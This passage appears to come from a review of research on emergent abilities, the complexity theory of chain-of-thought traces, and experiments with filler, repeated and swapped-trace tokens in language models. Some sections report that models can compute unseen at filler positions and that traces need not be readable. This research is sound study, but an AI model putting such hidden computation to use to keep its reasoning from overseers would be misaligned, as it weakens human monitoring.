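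Most of this difference arises because the models scoring near zero had not learned to answer with one of the permitted letters. Something similar may account for part of the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found. But they also tested RACE, a reading test with the same kind of multiple-choice prompt, and its scores rose from the start. They think MMLU has a threshold because its questions are harder.

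*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces similar jumps to attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a network draws on at a given position. The study followed Pythia, a family of public models, through training, with ten random starting points for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, when a model learned an attention pattern that the task needed. This supports the idea that some jumps are real changes in the network. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes. It acknowledges that test scores can create false jumps, so it measures the network itself. The models in both studies are far smaller than the ones that started the debate.

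### Predicting a jump and explaining it away

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict these jumps. They took models that scored no better than chance on a task and trained them further on examples of it. With this extra training, the ability appeared in weaker models than before, and using more examples made it appear in still weaker ones. They then fitted a curve to these shifts and extrapolated it back to zero examples to predict when a model would gain the ability without extra training. In some cases, they could correctly predict a jump in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

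This contradicts the claim that nobody can predict an emergent ability from smaller models, at least for small increases in compute. The simplest kind of prediction, extending a flat line, does fail. But a fourfold increase is small compared with the almost ninefold increase between the PaLM model that failed on Word in Context and the one that succeeded. The method also requires someone to have thought of the task and collected examples, so it gives little warning of an ability that nobody is looking for.

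In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2023), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues accept that large models do better on these tests but deny that they have gained many separate abilities. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. Wei and colleagues had used such examples to measure most of the abilities they listed. When Lu and colleagues gave no examples and tested models that had not been trained to follow instructions, most of the supposedly emergent abilities disappeared. They attribute the apparent abilities to in-context learning combined with the model's memory and its knowledge of language, and they think models trained to follow instructions rely on much the same mechanism.

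If this argument is right, only a few things need explaining instead of dozens. In-context learning also improves with scale, and how it works still needs explaining. The argument also leaves open whether the models reason, since a person who solves an equation after seeing two solved examples has learned from examples but may also have reasoned. The experiment doesn't cover models like R1-Zero, which write long traces without examples in the prompt.

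### Combining skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal (2023) argue from theory that larger models must get better at combining skills, including in combinations that never occurred in their training text. They assume that the loss falls as the scaling laws predict, and that understanding a piece of text takes several skills, combined more or less at random. These skills might include following a metaphor, doing arithmetic or working out what "it" refers to.

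The core of the argument is arithmetic. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 10% of texts, each of which needs k skills. Under typical scaling laws, a tenfold increase in parameters and data halves the avoidable part of the loss, and in their theory the rate of mistakes halves too, to 5%. If two texts are joined into one that needs 2k skills, the larger model gets both halves right with probability 0.95² ≈ 0.90. It therefore fails on about 10% of the joined texts, which means it handles 2k skills as well as the smaller model handled k.

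There are more than 8 trillion ways to choose five skills from a list of 1,000. Even a sentence or two for each combination would take more text than developers have used to train most models. A model that handles randomly chosen sets of five therefore can't have seen examples of all of them.

Arora and Goyal then tested this on real models with Yu, Kaur and others in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They picked a topic and several skills at random and asked a model to write a few sentences on the topic that showed all the skills. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills. They took this as a sign that it is more than a stochastic parrot, since some of the combinations were probably new to it.

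The theory leaves room for doubt. Two unrelated texts that each use k skills use 2k skills when placed side by side, but a reader doesn't have to combine those skills, as a single difficult problem would require. Real texts also don't mix skills at random. Metaphors, for example, are common in poems and rare in tax forms. And the theory takes the scaling laws as given, so it shows what would follow from them but doesn't explain how a network combines skills.

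This argument against the parrot description rebuts the claim that a model can only repeat or lightly edit what it has read. It doesn't refute the 2021 definition, which already allows for new combinations.

### Sudden, unpredictable and different in kind

People who call an ability emergent may mean that it appears suddenly, that nobody could have predicted it, or that it is different in kind from what came before. One of these can be true without the others. Water boils suddenly but at a predictable temperature, for example, while a coin toss is unpredictable but creates nothing new. McKenzie defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. He adds that nobody has established that abruptness or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence.

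Most of the dispute about scaling curves concerns the first two claims. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". But his experiments compared models of different sizes, so they have little bearing on how a whole relates to its parts.

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík thinks the debate about metrics and thresholds misses the point. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he argues that the abilities are truly emergent because they belong to the network rather than to any single unit, and because nobody can work out what the network will do from what its units do. For example, an image network can recognize cats even though no single unit in it does. He also stresses that networks are sensitive to their starting point. In one study, changing a single parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ before training had as much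 effect as starting over with completely different random numbers, which fits with Zhao and colleagues' findings about seeds. But by Havlík's standard, a small network that recognizes cats also has an emergent ability. If almost everything networks do is emergent, calling reasoning emergent doesn't distinguish it from their other abilities.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) require more than a jump in a test score to call a property emergent. (This is Melanie Mitchell, not the co-author of the parrots paper.) By their standard, a system has an emergent property when a few higher-level quantities can replace the many details underneath and still explain what the system does. For example, we can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking its molecules, because the molecular details mostly average out. To show emergence in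 a language model, researchers would have to find a similarly compact description of what happens inside it, which a scaling curve can't provide.

The Othello network comes close to meeting this standard, because a description of the board's 64 squares accounts for much of what its activations do. Researchers discovered this without needing to observe a jump. The network that predicted orbits was almost perfectly accurate, but Vafa and colleagues found no simple force law behind its predictions.

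Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence. They sum up emergence with Anderson's phrase "more is different" and intelligence with "less is more", because they think of intelligence as solving problems with less and less effort. A calculator and a mathematician can both multiply, but the mathematician can apply a few general ideas to many kinds of problems. By this measure, a model that solves harder problems only by writing longer traces has become more capable but not necessarily more intelligent.

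## What intermediate tokens let a transformer compute in theory

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time, memory or hardware needed to solve them. Since 2023, researchers have used it to work out which problems a transformer can solve in one forward pass and which it can solve only if it writes intermediate tokens first. Some of their results are limits that apply to every transformer of a given kind, however it is trained.

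### Why one forward pass is limited

At each position in the text, a transformer layer reads the output of the layer below at that position and earlier ones. A result computed in layer 10 can therefore affect layer 11 but never layer 9, at any position. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the number of layers limits how many steps one pass can complete. A longer input doesn't raise this limit, because it adds positions, which the network processes in parallel, but no layers.

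To prove results about this limit, researchers compare a forward pass to a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates that combine zeros and ones. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if any of them is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its input. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when, as the input length n grows, their depth stays constant and their number of gates grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

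Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier proof that a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that the network stores each number with about log n bits, just enough to count up to n, the number of input tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, instead assume a fixed number of bits. This lowers the limit to AC0, a class whose circuits have no majority gates and provably can't tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Both assumptions are reasonable approximations, because real models use 16 or 32 bits per number and log n is about 20 for an input of a million tokens.

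According to *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), TC0 includes sorting a list, adding n numbers, and multiplying or dividing numbers of any length. So in principle, a transformer does not need a trace to multiply 17 by 23, or even two 100-digit numbers.

### Five cups

Suppose someone lines up five cups, A to E, swaps two of them at a time, and asks for the final order after n swaps. With two cups, the answer would depend only on whether n is odd or even. With five, the sequence of the swaps matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two positions and then the second and third gives BCADE, while making the same two swaps in the opposite sequence gives CABDE.

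Applying the swaps one at a time takes n steps. A faster method combines each pair of neighboring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combines neighboring pairs of those rearrangements, and so on. Each round halves the number that remain, so 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds and about a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, but it eventually exceeds the number of layers in any network of fixed depth. Problems that circuits can solve in depth proportional to log n, using gates with at most two inputs, form the class NC1.

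There might be a cleverer method that needs the same number of rounds for any n, but nobody has found one, and a theorem from the 1980s suggests that nobody will. David Barrington proved that a simple circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into a question about rearranging five items. If constant-depth circuits could track five cups, they could therefore solve everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ (TC0 ≠ NC1), but nobody has proved it. The claim that a single forward pass cannot track long sequences of swaps depends on this conjecture.

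Barrington's theorem is about arbitrary rearrangements, but restricting the game to swaps doesn't make it easier. The theorem already holds for the rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, and exactly four swaps are enough to produce any of those. Having five cups does matter, because constant-depth circuits are enough for four or fewer.

The problem becomes easy if the model writes down the order after every swap. After the first swap it writes BACDE. The next pass reads that line and the second swap, and writes BCADE. Each pass carries out one swap, which takes the same few layers however many swaps the game has.

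Later passes can read the activations from earlier positions, but those activations only flow upward through the layers. If the network has worked out the current order in its top layer, no lower layer can use that result until the model writes it as a token, which enters at the bottom. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

He and colleagues measured how many rearrangements in a row small transformers can track without writing intermediate tokens. They used the 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce, and during training they gave the networks the correct running result at every position. A network with two layers could track about 8 rearrangements, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. The longest sequences had 128. Networks that had learned to write out each running result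 made no errors at any length tested.

### How computing power grows with the length of the trace

Merrill and Sabharwal report that Feng, Zhang and colleagues had shown earlier in 2023 how a trace lets transformers solve a particular problem in modular arithmetic that they probably can't solve without one. Merrill and Sabharwal then asked what a trace of a given length makes possible in general. They write CoT(t) for the problems that some transformer can solve with t intermediate tokens, where t may depend on the input length n, and prove that

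TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. TIME(t) is the set of problems it can solve in about t steps, and SPACE(t + log n) is the set it can solve with about t + log n cells of memory.

The proof of the left half builds a transformer that imitates the machine. Each token records the symbol written, the direction of movement and the machine's new state in one step. No token contains the whole tape, so the network finds the symbol at the current position by searching back through the trace for the latest token that records a write there. The right half holds because imitating the transformer only requires storing the trace and rerunning the network on it.

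| Length of the trace | Tokens for n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | 10 | At most the problems solvable with about log n cells of memory |
| About n | 1,000 | Everything a Turing machine can solve in about n steps, including the five cups |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² | 1,000,000 | With any polynomial allowed, exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time |

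The results on what a transformer can do with a trace assume an idealized transformer. Its attention averages over the highest-scoring tokens and ignores all others, each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself, and the network normalizes its activations in a slightly unusual way. The limits on what a transformer can do hold even without these assumptions.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits. If a circuit with T gates solves a problem, then a transformer that writes about T tokens can solve it too. Each token is the output of one gate, a 0 or a 1. The position encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence, also specify which gate comes next and where its inputs are. This is a generous assumption because it allows a different circuit to be stored for every input length, while a commercial model has to handle all lengths with the same parameters.

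These papers also give some lower bounds on trace length. Merrill and Sabharwal couldn't name any reasoning problem for which about log n tokens would help. Under Li and colleagues' assumptions, a trace that short doesn't let a transformer solve any problem outside TC0. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are only n possible traces of length log n. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, find the one the model would have written, and read off its answer, without getting deeper as n grows. With a larger vocabulary, the number of traces is still only a fixed power of n, so the argument still works. Therefore, if TC0 ≠ NC1, the trace for the five cups must grow faster than log n, though n lines are enough.

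Another example is finding out whether you can get from one junction to another along one-way streets. A transformer can solve this with a trace of about n² tokens but, assuming another standard conjecture, not with one of about log n tokens.

### Blank tokens add parallel work

Theorists call the use of filler tokens "padding." Because these tokens are all known in advance, the network can process them and the question in a single pass.

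Padding the input with blank tokens can still help. Suppose a transformer has to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Attention compares positions in pairs, so it is not obvious how a single pass over a list of 100 numbers could check every triple. With a million blank tokens, the network can assign one ordered triple to each token, compute all the sums in parallel, and then check whether any of them is zero. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, use this idea to prove that transformers with a polynomial number of blank tokens can solve every problem in TC0. Earlier work had shown only that they can't solve anything outside it.

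Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, build on this and on results by London and Kanade (2025). They find that what a padded transformer can compute depends on the precision of its numbers, but not on the type of attention or the width of the network, provided that each position has at least enough bits to record where it is in the input. With fixed precision, padded transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC0, and with precision that grows with the length of the input, they can solve exactly those in TC0.

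If TC0 ≠ NC1, no polynomial amount of padding will let a transformer with a fixed number of layers follow the five cups through an arbitrarily long game. Blank tokens let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't add layers, so the model gets no additional rounds in sequence. Repeating a block of layers, which is called looping, is one way to add rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that with padding and about log n repetitions, a transformer can solve a class of problems that includes all of NC1. Such a network could track the cups without writing anything, so written tokens are only one way to get the sequential rounds these problems require.

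### Why the content of the trace matters in theory

On problems like the five cups, the trace helps because it carries the current state from one pass to the next. He et al. formalize this as a theorem. Suppose a model writes a full trace, and an experimenter then replaces it with text that doesn't depend on what the model wrote, such as filler tokens or a restatement of the question. The thousands of passes that produced the original trace no longer affect the answer. The answer comes only from the simple replacement and a final pass, which together amount to a circuit of constant depth. The model therefore can't do better than the best such circuit, however it was trained.

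For rearrangements of five items, the best such circuit would be hardly better than guessing, even on randomly chosen sequences. Suppose a circuit did slightly better than chance on random sequences. Someone with a particular sequence to solve could disguise it as a random one by inserting a random rearrangement after each step and undoing it before the next. Removing the disguise from the circuit's answer would give a weak clue to the real answer, and combining the clues from many disguises would identify it. The whole procedure fits in a circuit of constant depth, which contradicts the conjecture. In He and colleagues' experiments, small networks fell from perfect scores to between 1.5% and 1.9% when filler, random tokens or a template replaced their traces, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing among the 60 possible results.

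The class of problems that a language model can solve depends on how many tokens it may write. For this reason, Boman rejects the unqualified claim that a chain of thought adds no real ability because the model just runs the same network again.

He and colleagues also show that no constant-depth procedure can write a trace close to the ones that raise a model's accuracy above the limit for such procedures. For a long enough game with five cups, a model therefore can't work out the answer in its first pass and then invent steps to match, though its trace could still be incomplete or misleading about the process. This applies only to problems that a single pass can't solve. Many problems may be solvable in a single pass, and for those a model could write the same sort of text after settling on its answer.

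### What the theorems leave open

A theoretical limit on a kind of model applies to every model of that kind, including future ones. A proof that transformers can do something shows only that suitable parameters exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this doesn't guarantee training will find them.

Some evidence suggests that training can find these solutions when it supplies the intermediate steps. Li and colleagues trained three groups of small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items. The first group learned only from final answers. The second also had the running results as training targets but couldn't read them back. The third wrote the running results as tokens and used them as input. Only the third group did well, while the others mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing one of five numbers. The second and third groups had the same information about the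 intermediate steps during training, so the third group's advantage over the second must come from having the tokens as input.

He and colleagues also trained networks to write only every second or third running result, or even fewer, and none did better than guessing. They conclude that a trace helps only if it grows with the input, but a trace with half as many lines also grows with the input. A four-layer network that can track 30 rearrangements without a trace should easily be able to combine a few in one pass, so these networks probably had enough layers but failed to learn the method.

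Large models struggle with this task too. He and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B the same problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object, and listed what each rotation does. With its full trace, the model was right 62% of the time for four rotations, 29% for eight, and at most 7.5% for more than eight, although a dozen or so short lines would have been enough to work out the answer. Without a trace, it scored at most 3%, even for four rotations. A small two-layer network can track eight, so a lack of layers doesn't explain this failure. More likely, the model's training had not prepared it to do such a task without writing out the steps.

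The theorems also don't require the trace to be readable. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so a model could record the current order after each swap as one of 120 unrelated words. The trace might be "lamp, river, Tuesday" and still contain everything the next pass needs. The traces in the proofs would mean little to a reader, since one kind is a string of zeros and ones from the gates of a circuit and the other is a list of changes to a tape. Later passes depend on the trace's content, but that doesn't imply that a person can understand it or that the model uses its ordinary meaning.

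Finally, it isn't clear how many everyday questions need serial steps. All these results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. For inputs up to any fixed length, a big enough circuit could store all the answers. A school word problem takes only a few calculations, and a model with dozens of layers may well be able to do them in one pass. Yet traces greatly improved scores on such problems in the 2022 experiments, and the limits on serial computation may have little to do with it. Short, familiar steps may be easier to learn from text than a method for doing the whole calculation at once. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) finds that the content of the extra tokens matters more than their number, but concludes that neither added computation nor added content fully explains its results.

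## Experiments with meaningless, wrong and swapped intermediate tokens

A trace can help a model in at least two ways. Each token adds a forward pass, and the tokens record results that later passes can use. To separate these effects, researchers keep the extra tokens but remove or corrupt their content. They replace the steps with dots, pair each problem with another problem's trace, or train a model on traces with false arithmetic. If accuracy still rises, the ordinary meaning of the steps can't be the cause.

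### Learning to use dots

Dots did not improve accuracy in Wei and colleagues' 2022 experiments, and Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 later did no better with filler tokens than without. But nobody had trained those models to use dots. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small networks to use them on a problem that splits easily into parallel parts. The network is given a list of short digit strings and must output whether any three of them add up to zero when each digit position is added separately and only the last digit of each sum counts. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because their first digits add up to 10, which counts as 0, and so do their second digits.

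The network had four layers and 34 million parameters, and it trained on 10 million examples. With lists of six strings, it learned the task with or without dots. With lists of twelve, it got 100% right with dots. Without dots it got 66% right, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random, even though the networks without dots had trained for five times as many steps.

This fits the theory of padding from the previous section, since each dot can be used to add up one pair of strings and the next layer can check for a third that completes the sum. To test whether the network used the dots this way, Pfau and colleagues froze a trained network and retrained only its last attention layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This is roughly as expected, because they had supplied about twice as many dots as there were pairs.

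Teaching the networks to use the dots was difficult. Half the training examples had the sums of the pairs written out in place of the dots. Networks trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on lists of fourteen. When Pfau and colleagues used written examples that solved the problem serially, with each step depending on an earlier result, the network failed to benefit from dots in eight of nine training runs. People mostly write out solutions serially, so ordinary text may teach a model little about using filler.

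In *Think Before You Speak*, Sachin Goyal and colleagues tested another approach, giving the model a meaningless pause token whose internal representation it adjusts during training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that the pauses improved scores across benchmarks when they were included from the first stage of training, but gave mixed results when Goyal's team added them only at the end of training.

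### Deployed models that gain from filler

In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported that some recent commercial models benefit from filler without special training. Brauer and colleagues cite his result for Gemini 3 Pro. Its accuracy on questions that chain three facts together rose from 18% to 34% when 300 counting tokens came before the answer.

Brauer and colleagues found similar gains from filler in two openly available models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Their prompts began with five solved examples that also contained filler. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%, whether the filler was dots, numbers in order or the alphabet. On small systems of equations it rose from 31% to 61%, but on questions that required adding two numerical facts, it rose only from 21% to 24%. Filler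 placed before the question didn't help. This makes sense if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question, because a token can draw only on what comes before it.

The researchers also looked for this work in the activations. They converted the activations at each dot and layer into token probabilities, the way the network normally does after its last layer. When a question required two facts, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two facts still appeared but the sum did not.

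Next they copied the cached activations at the dots from one question into another question that added the same number to a different fact. The model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, and in the other cases that answer often became much more probable. So the answer depends partly on what happens at the dots. On the systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered directly, but were spread over more positions, so the process looked more like a single forward pass using extra positions than like a written solution.

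The gains are uneven across models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. GPT-5.2 gained three points on the arithmetic and lost about two on the multiplication, while Qwen3-235B gained on neither. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, 30 points on arithmetic. This result and those for GPT-5.2 are less certain because the researchers themselves couldn't insert the filler into these models' answers, which may have skewed the samples.

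They also tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B, including animal names, digits of pi and Fibonacci numbers. The kinds that hurt multiplication most when the prompt had no solved examples helped most when it had ten. In one test without examples, filler still helped when the researchers blocked it from drawing on the question. That gain can't have come from calculation about the question, but may have come from a change in how the model distributes its attention. A gain from filler therefore doesn't by itself show hidden calculation, and Brauer and colleagues' transplants are stronger evidence for it.

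Baherwani and colleagues then tried to train Qwen3-235B to use filler, both by reinforcement learning and by example, but neither method gave it a lasting advantage. They add that even where filler helps, it helps much less than a written chain of thought.

### Repeating the question

Greenblatt also found gains from repeating the problem. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this on seven models in February and March 2025, asking them to answer without a reasoning trace. Sending the whole prompt twice raised accuracy significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and lowered it significantly in none. Their threshold for significance was lenient, but chance would have produced about as many significant drops as gains.

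A repeated prompt differs from filler because every word in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so when the answer options come before the question, the model first processes them without the question. Repetition helped more with this order, as the explanation predicts. The gains were largest on artificial tasks such as finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

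When Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompt to the same length with periods, accuracy didn't improve. DeepSeek V3, one of the models they tested, did gain from dots in Brauer and colleagues' tests. The prompts may explain the difference, because Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the periods, while Brauer and colleagues included solved examples with dots before the answer. When the prompt asked for step-by-step work, repeating it made little difference (5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties). Reasoning models often begin a trace by restating the problem, so they may already get the benefit of repetition.

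### Checking a trace line by line

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) studied traces that, unlike filler, have content, though the content may be wrong. The group includes Subbarao Kambhampati, who also led the position paper against calling traces "thinking". English traces are hard to mark as right or wrong, so the group used traces that a program could check.

The task was to find a path through a grid of 30 × 30 cells, some of which are walls. A standard algorithm called A* solves this by keeping an open list of cells to explore and repeatedly choosing the one with the lowest value of

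f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start to that cell and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance from the cell to the goal, ignoring walls. Suppose the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5). The line "create 1 4 c1 c2" then records that the algorithm has added cell (1, 4) to the open list, one step from the start and at least two from the goal. A "close" line records that it has finished with a cell. A full trace can run to thousands of tokens.

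The researchers trained a model with the design of a small Qwen model and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, starting from random parameters, on 500,000 mazes. Each example contained the maze, the A* trace and the path. They then wrote a checker that replays a model's trace one operation at a time and rejects it at the first illegal operation, such as opening a wall cell or closing a cell that was never opened. The checker also rejects a trace if its search leads to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer.

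One model was trained on mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, which have corridors and no loops. It found a correct path in 79.9% of new mazes of this kind, and 97.7% of those paths followed a fully valid trace. Another model was trained on grids with randomly placed walls. It found a correct path in 56.2% of new grids, and 81.1% of those paths followed a fully valid trace, while the other 18.9% followed a flawed one.

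The link between valid traces and correct paths weakened further on longer problems. A model trained on 50,000 mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved only 16.2% of mazes that needed traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. About half of those correct paths came after an invalid trace.

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a valid trace does not reliably predict a correct path, but their error counts suggest a closer link. Across all five kinds of test maze, the random-wall model found a correct path after about 97% of its valid traces but only about 10% of its invalid ones. The 97% is partly a result of the checker requiring the path to match the trace. That requirement doesn't explain why invalid traces were usually followed by incorrect paths. Still, these figures don't show that the path depended on the trace, since a hard maze could cause errors in both.

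### Traces from other mazes

To test whether the content of the traces mattered, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled them among the training problems, so that each maze came with its own correct path but the search trace from another maze. Given a new maze, models trained on this swapped data wrote a trace that belonged to a different maze, which the checker rejected every time, and then gave the path for the maze in the prompt.

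The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which each model found a correct path. Kruskal's algorithm and depth-first generation also produce corridors without loops, while a "drunkard's walk" produces open, cave-like spaces.

| Training mazes | Traces in training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
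| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Swapped traces were about as good as correct ones for the models trained on Wilson mazes, and far better for those trained on random walls. The random-wall result held when the researchers started from different random parameters and when they shuffled the traces differently. This result is striking because a swapped trace contains nothing about the maze the model has to solve.

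Swapped traces may help for at least two reasons. They may act as filler, giving the model thousands of extra positions in which to compute a solution to the real maze. Or they may help only during training. A trace from the wrong maze still shows which cells are neighbors and how distances add up, so a model trained to predict it may learn much more about grids than a model trained on paths alone. One could test which explanation is right by having a model trained on swapped traces answer without writing a trace.

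Neither explanation accounts for why models trained on correct traces did worse. These models may learn to copy the path from their own search, so one mistake in thousands of tokens can make the answer wrong. A model trained on swapped traces has to learn to find the path without relying on the trace.

Training on a mix of correct and swapped traces gave worse results than training on either kind alone. With 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy fell to 64.7% when a quarter of the traces were swapped and to about 60% when three quarters were. When all were swapped, accuracy matched or exceeded that with correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that the consistency of the traces matters, not their correctness. A simple explanation for the drop is that a model trained on a mixture has no way to determine whether to use its trace or ignore it.

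### Reinforcement learning and trace validity

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained their models further with the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, rewarding only the path, not the trace. All the models improved, and those trained on swapped traces stayed ahead. On Wilson mazes, the model trained on swapped traces reached 99.5%, compared with 89.6% for the model trained on correct traces.

After reinforcement learning, the share of correct paths with a valid trace stayed at about 98% for the Wilson model but fell from 81.1% to 43.4% for the random-wall model. The random-wall model's accuracy on new random-wall mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%. By the same calculation as before, it now found a correct path after about 53% of its invalid traces, up from 10%. This is better evidence for a loose link than the results before reinforcement learning, though one might also expect it when only the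 answer earns a reward.

### Long traces on easy problems

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the length of a model's trace in the maze experiments was largely unrelated to the difficulty of the problem, which can be measured exactly by the length of the trace A* would produce. This counts against the common view that a long trace is a sign of a model working harder on a harder problem.

That claim is too strong for mazes like those in training. On Wilson mazes, the rank correlation between the two lengths was 0.98 for the Wilson model, so it almost always wrote longer traces for harder mazes. On random-wall mazes the correlation was 0.02. The researchers also gave this model 100 grids in which the start and goal were in open space, a trivial problem for a person. It solved five and often wrote tokens until it hit the 32,000-token limit. Trace length therefore followed difficulty only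 on familiar mazes, and a very long trace on an easy problem was a sign that the problem was unfamiliar.

Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues drew a similar but broader conclusion in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained small models from scratch to transform strings of letters step by step, for instance by shifting each letter along the alphabet. They tested the models on new combinations of transformations, new lengths and new prompt formats. The models did well when the tests closely resembled their training data and poorly when they differed more, sometimes writing plausible steps that led to a wrong answer. The researchers describe chain of thought as reproducing patterns from training, and say it works only where those patterns apply.

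The design lets researchers know exactly what data a model was trained on, which is impossible with a commercial model. But a network trained only to transform letters has very little to generalize from. The experiment shows that fluent steps can hide a failure to generalize, though it doesn't show how far a model trained on much of the web can go before it fails in the same way.

### Wrong traces in pretrained models

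The maze study proves that a valid trace is not necessary for a gain in accuracy. Its main models have about 380 million parameters, know no language and do one task, so it doesn't follow that content is idle in a large reasoning model. Valmeekam and colleagues took a step in that direction by repeating the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model about twenty times larger. They wrote the A* traces as English sentences and trained it on 50,000 Wilson mazes. The percentages of correct paths were:

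| Traces in training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The content of the traces mattered in the one pretrained model that Valmeekam and colleagues tested. Training on swapped traces gave lower accuracy than training on correct traces for all five kinds of maze, and lower accuracy than training on paths alone, without traces, for four of the five. On depth-first mazes, correct traces raised accuracy by more than 20 points. Valmeekam and colleagues still consider these results largely consistent with the others, because training on swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%. But training on paths alone raised it to 99.7%, so the swapped traces added nothing there.

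In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, from the same group, trained small pretrained models to answer ordinary questions. Even after training on correct traces, the models often wrote a correct trace and then a wrong answer. With Llama-3.2-1B, this happened in up to 95% of cases on MARCO, a set of web search questions, but in at most 5.5% on bAbI, a set of questions about very simple stories. So a small model can learn to write correct steps without learning to use them, at least on some tasks.

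Bhambri and colleagues also compared different kinds of training traces. Traces from DeepSeek's R1 gave the highest accuracy for every model but one, and verifiably correct traces generated by a program gave the lowest. This shows that correctness alone doesn't make a good training trace. But R1's traces also differ from the program's in style, so the comparison can't show that correctness is unimportant. Valmeekam and colleagues report that this study's results were similar to their own for swapped traces.

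Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025) studied long mathematical traces of the kind that reasoning models write. When they corrupted the numbers in the training traces, the trained model lost little accuracy, but when they shuffled or deleted steps, it lost a lot. Their paper, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, has the subtitle "Structure, not content, is what matters!" The finding is less radical than the subtitle suggests, because the order of the steps in a proof is part of its content too. A swapped maze trace, by contrast, has no useful order for the maze at hand. A pretrained model can also already add, so it may learn from a flawed example when to check a result or try another approach, and still do its own arithmetic correctly.

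### The same steps in more words

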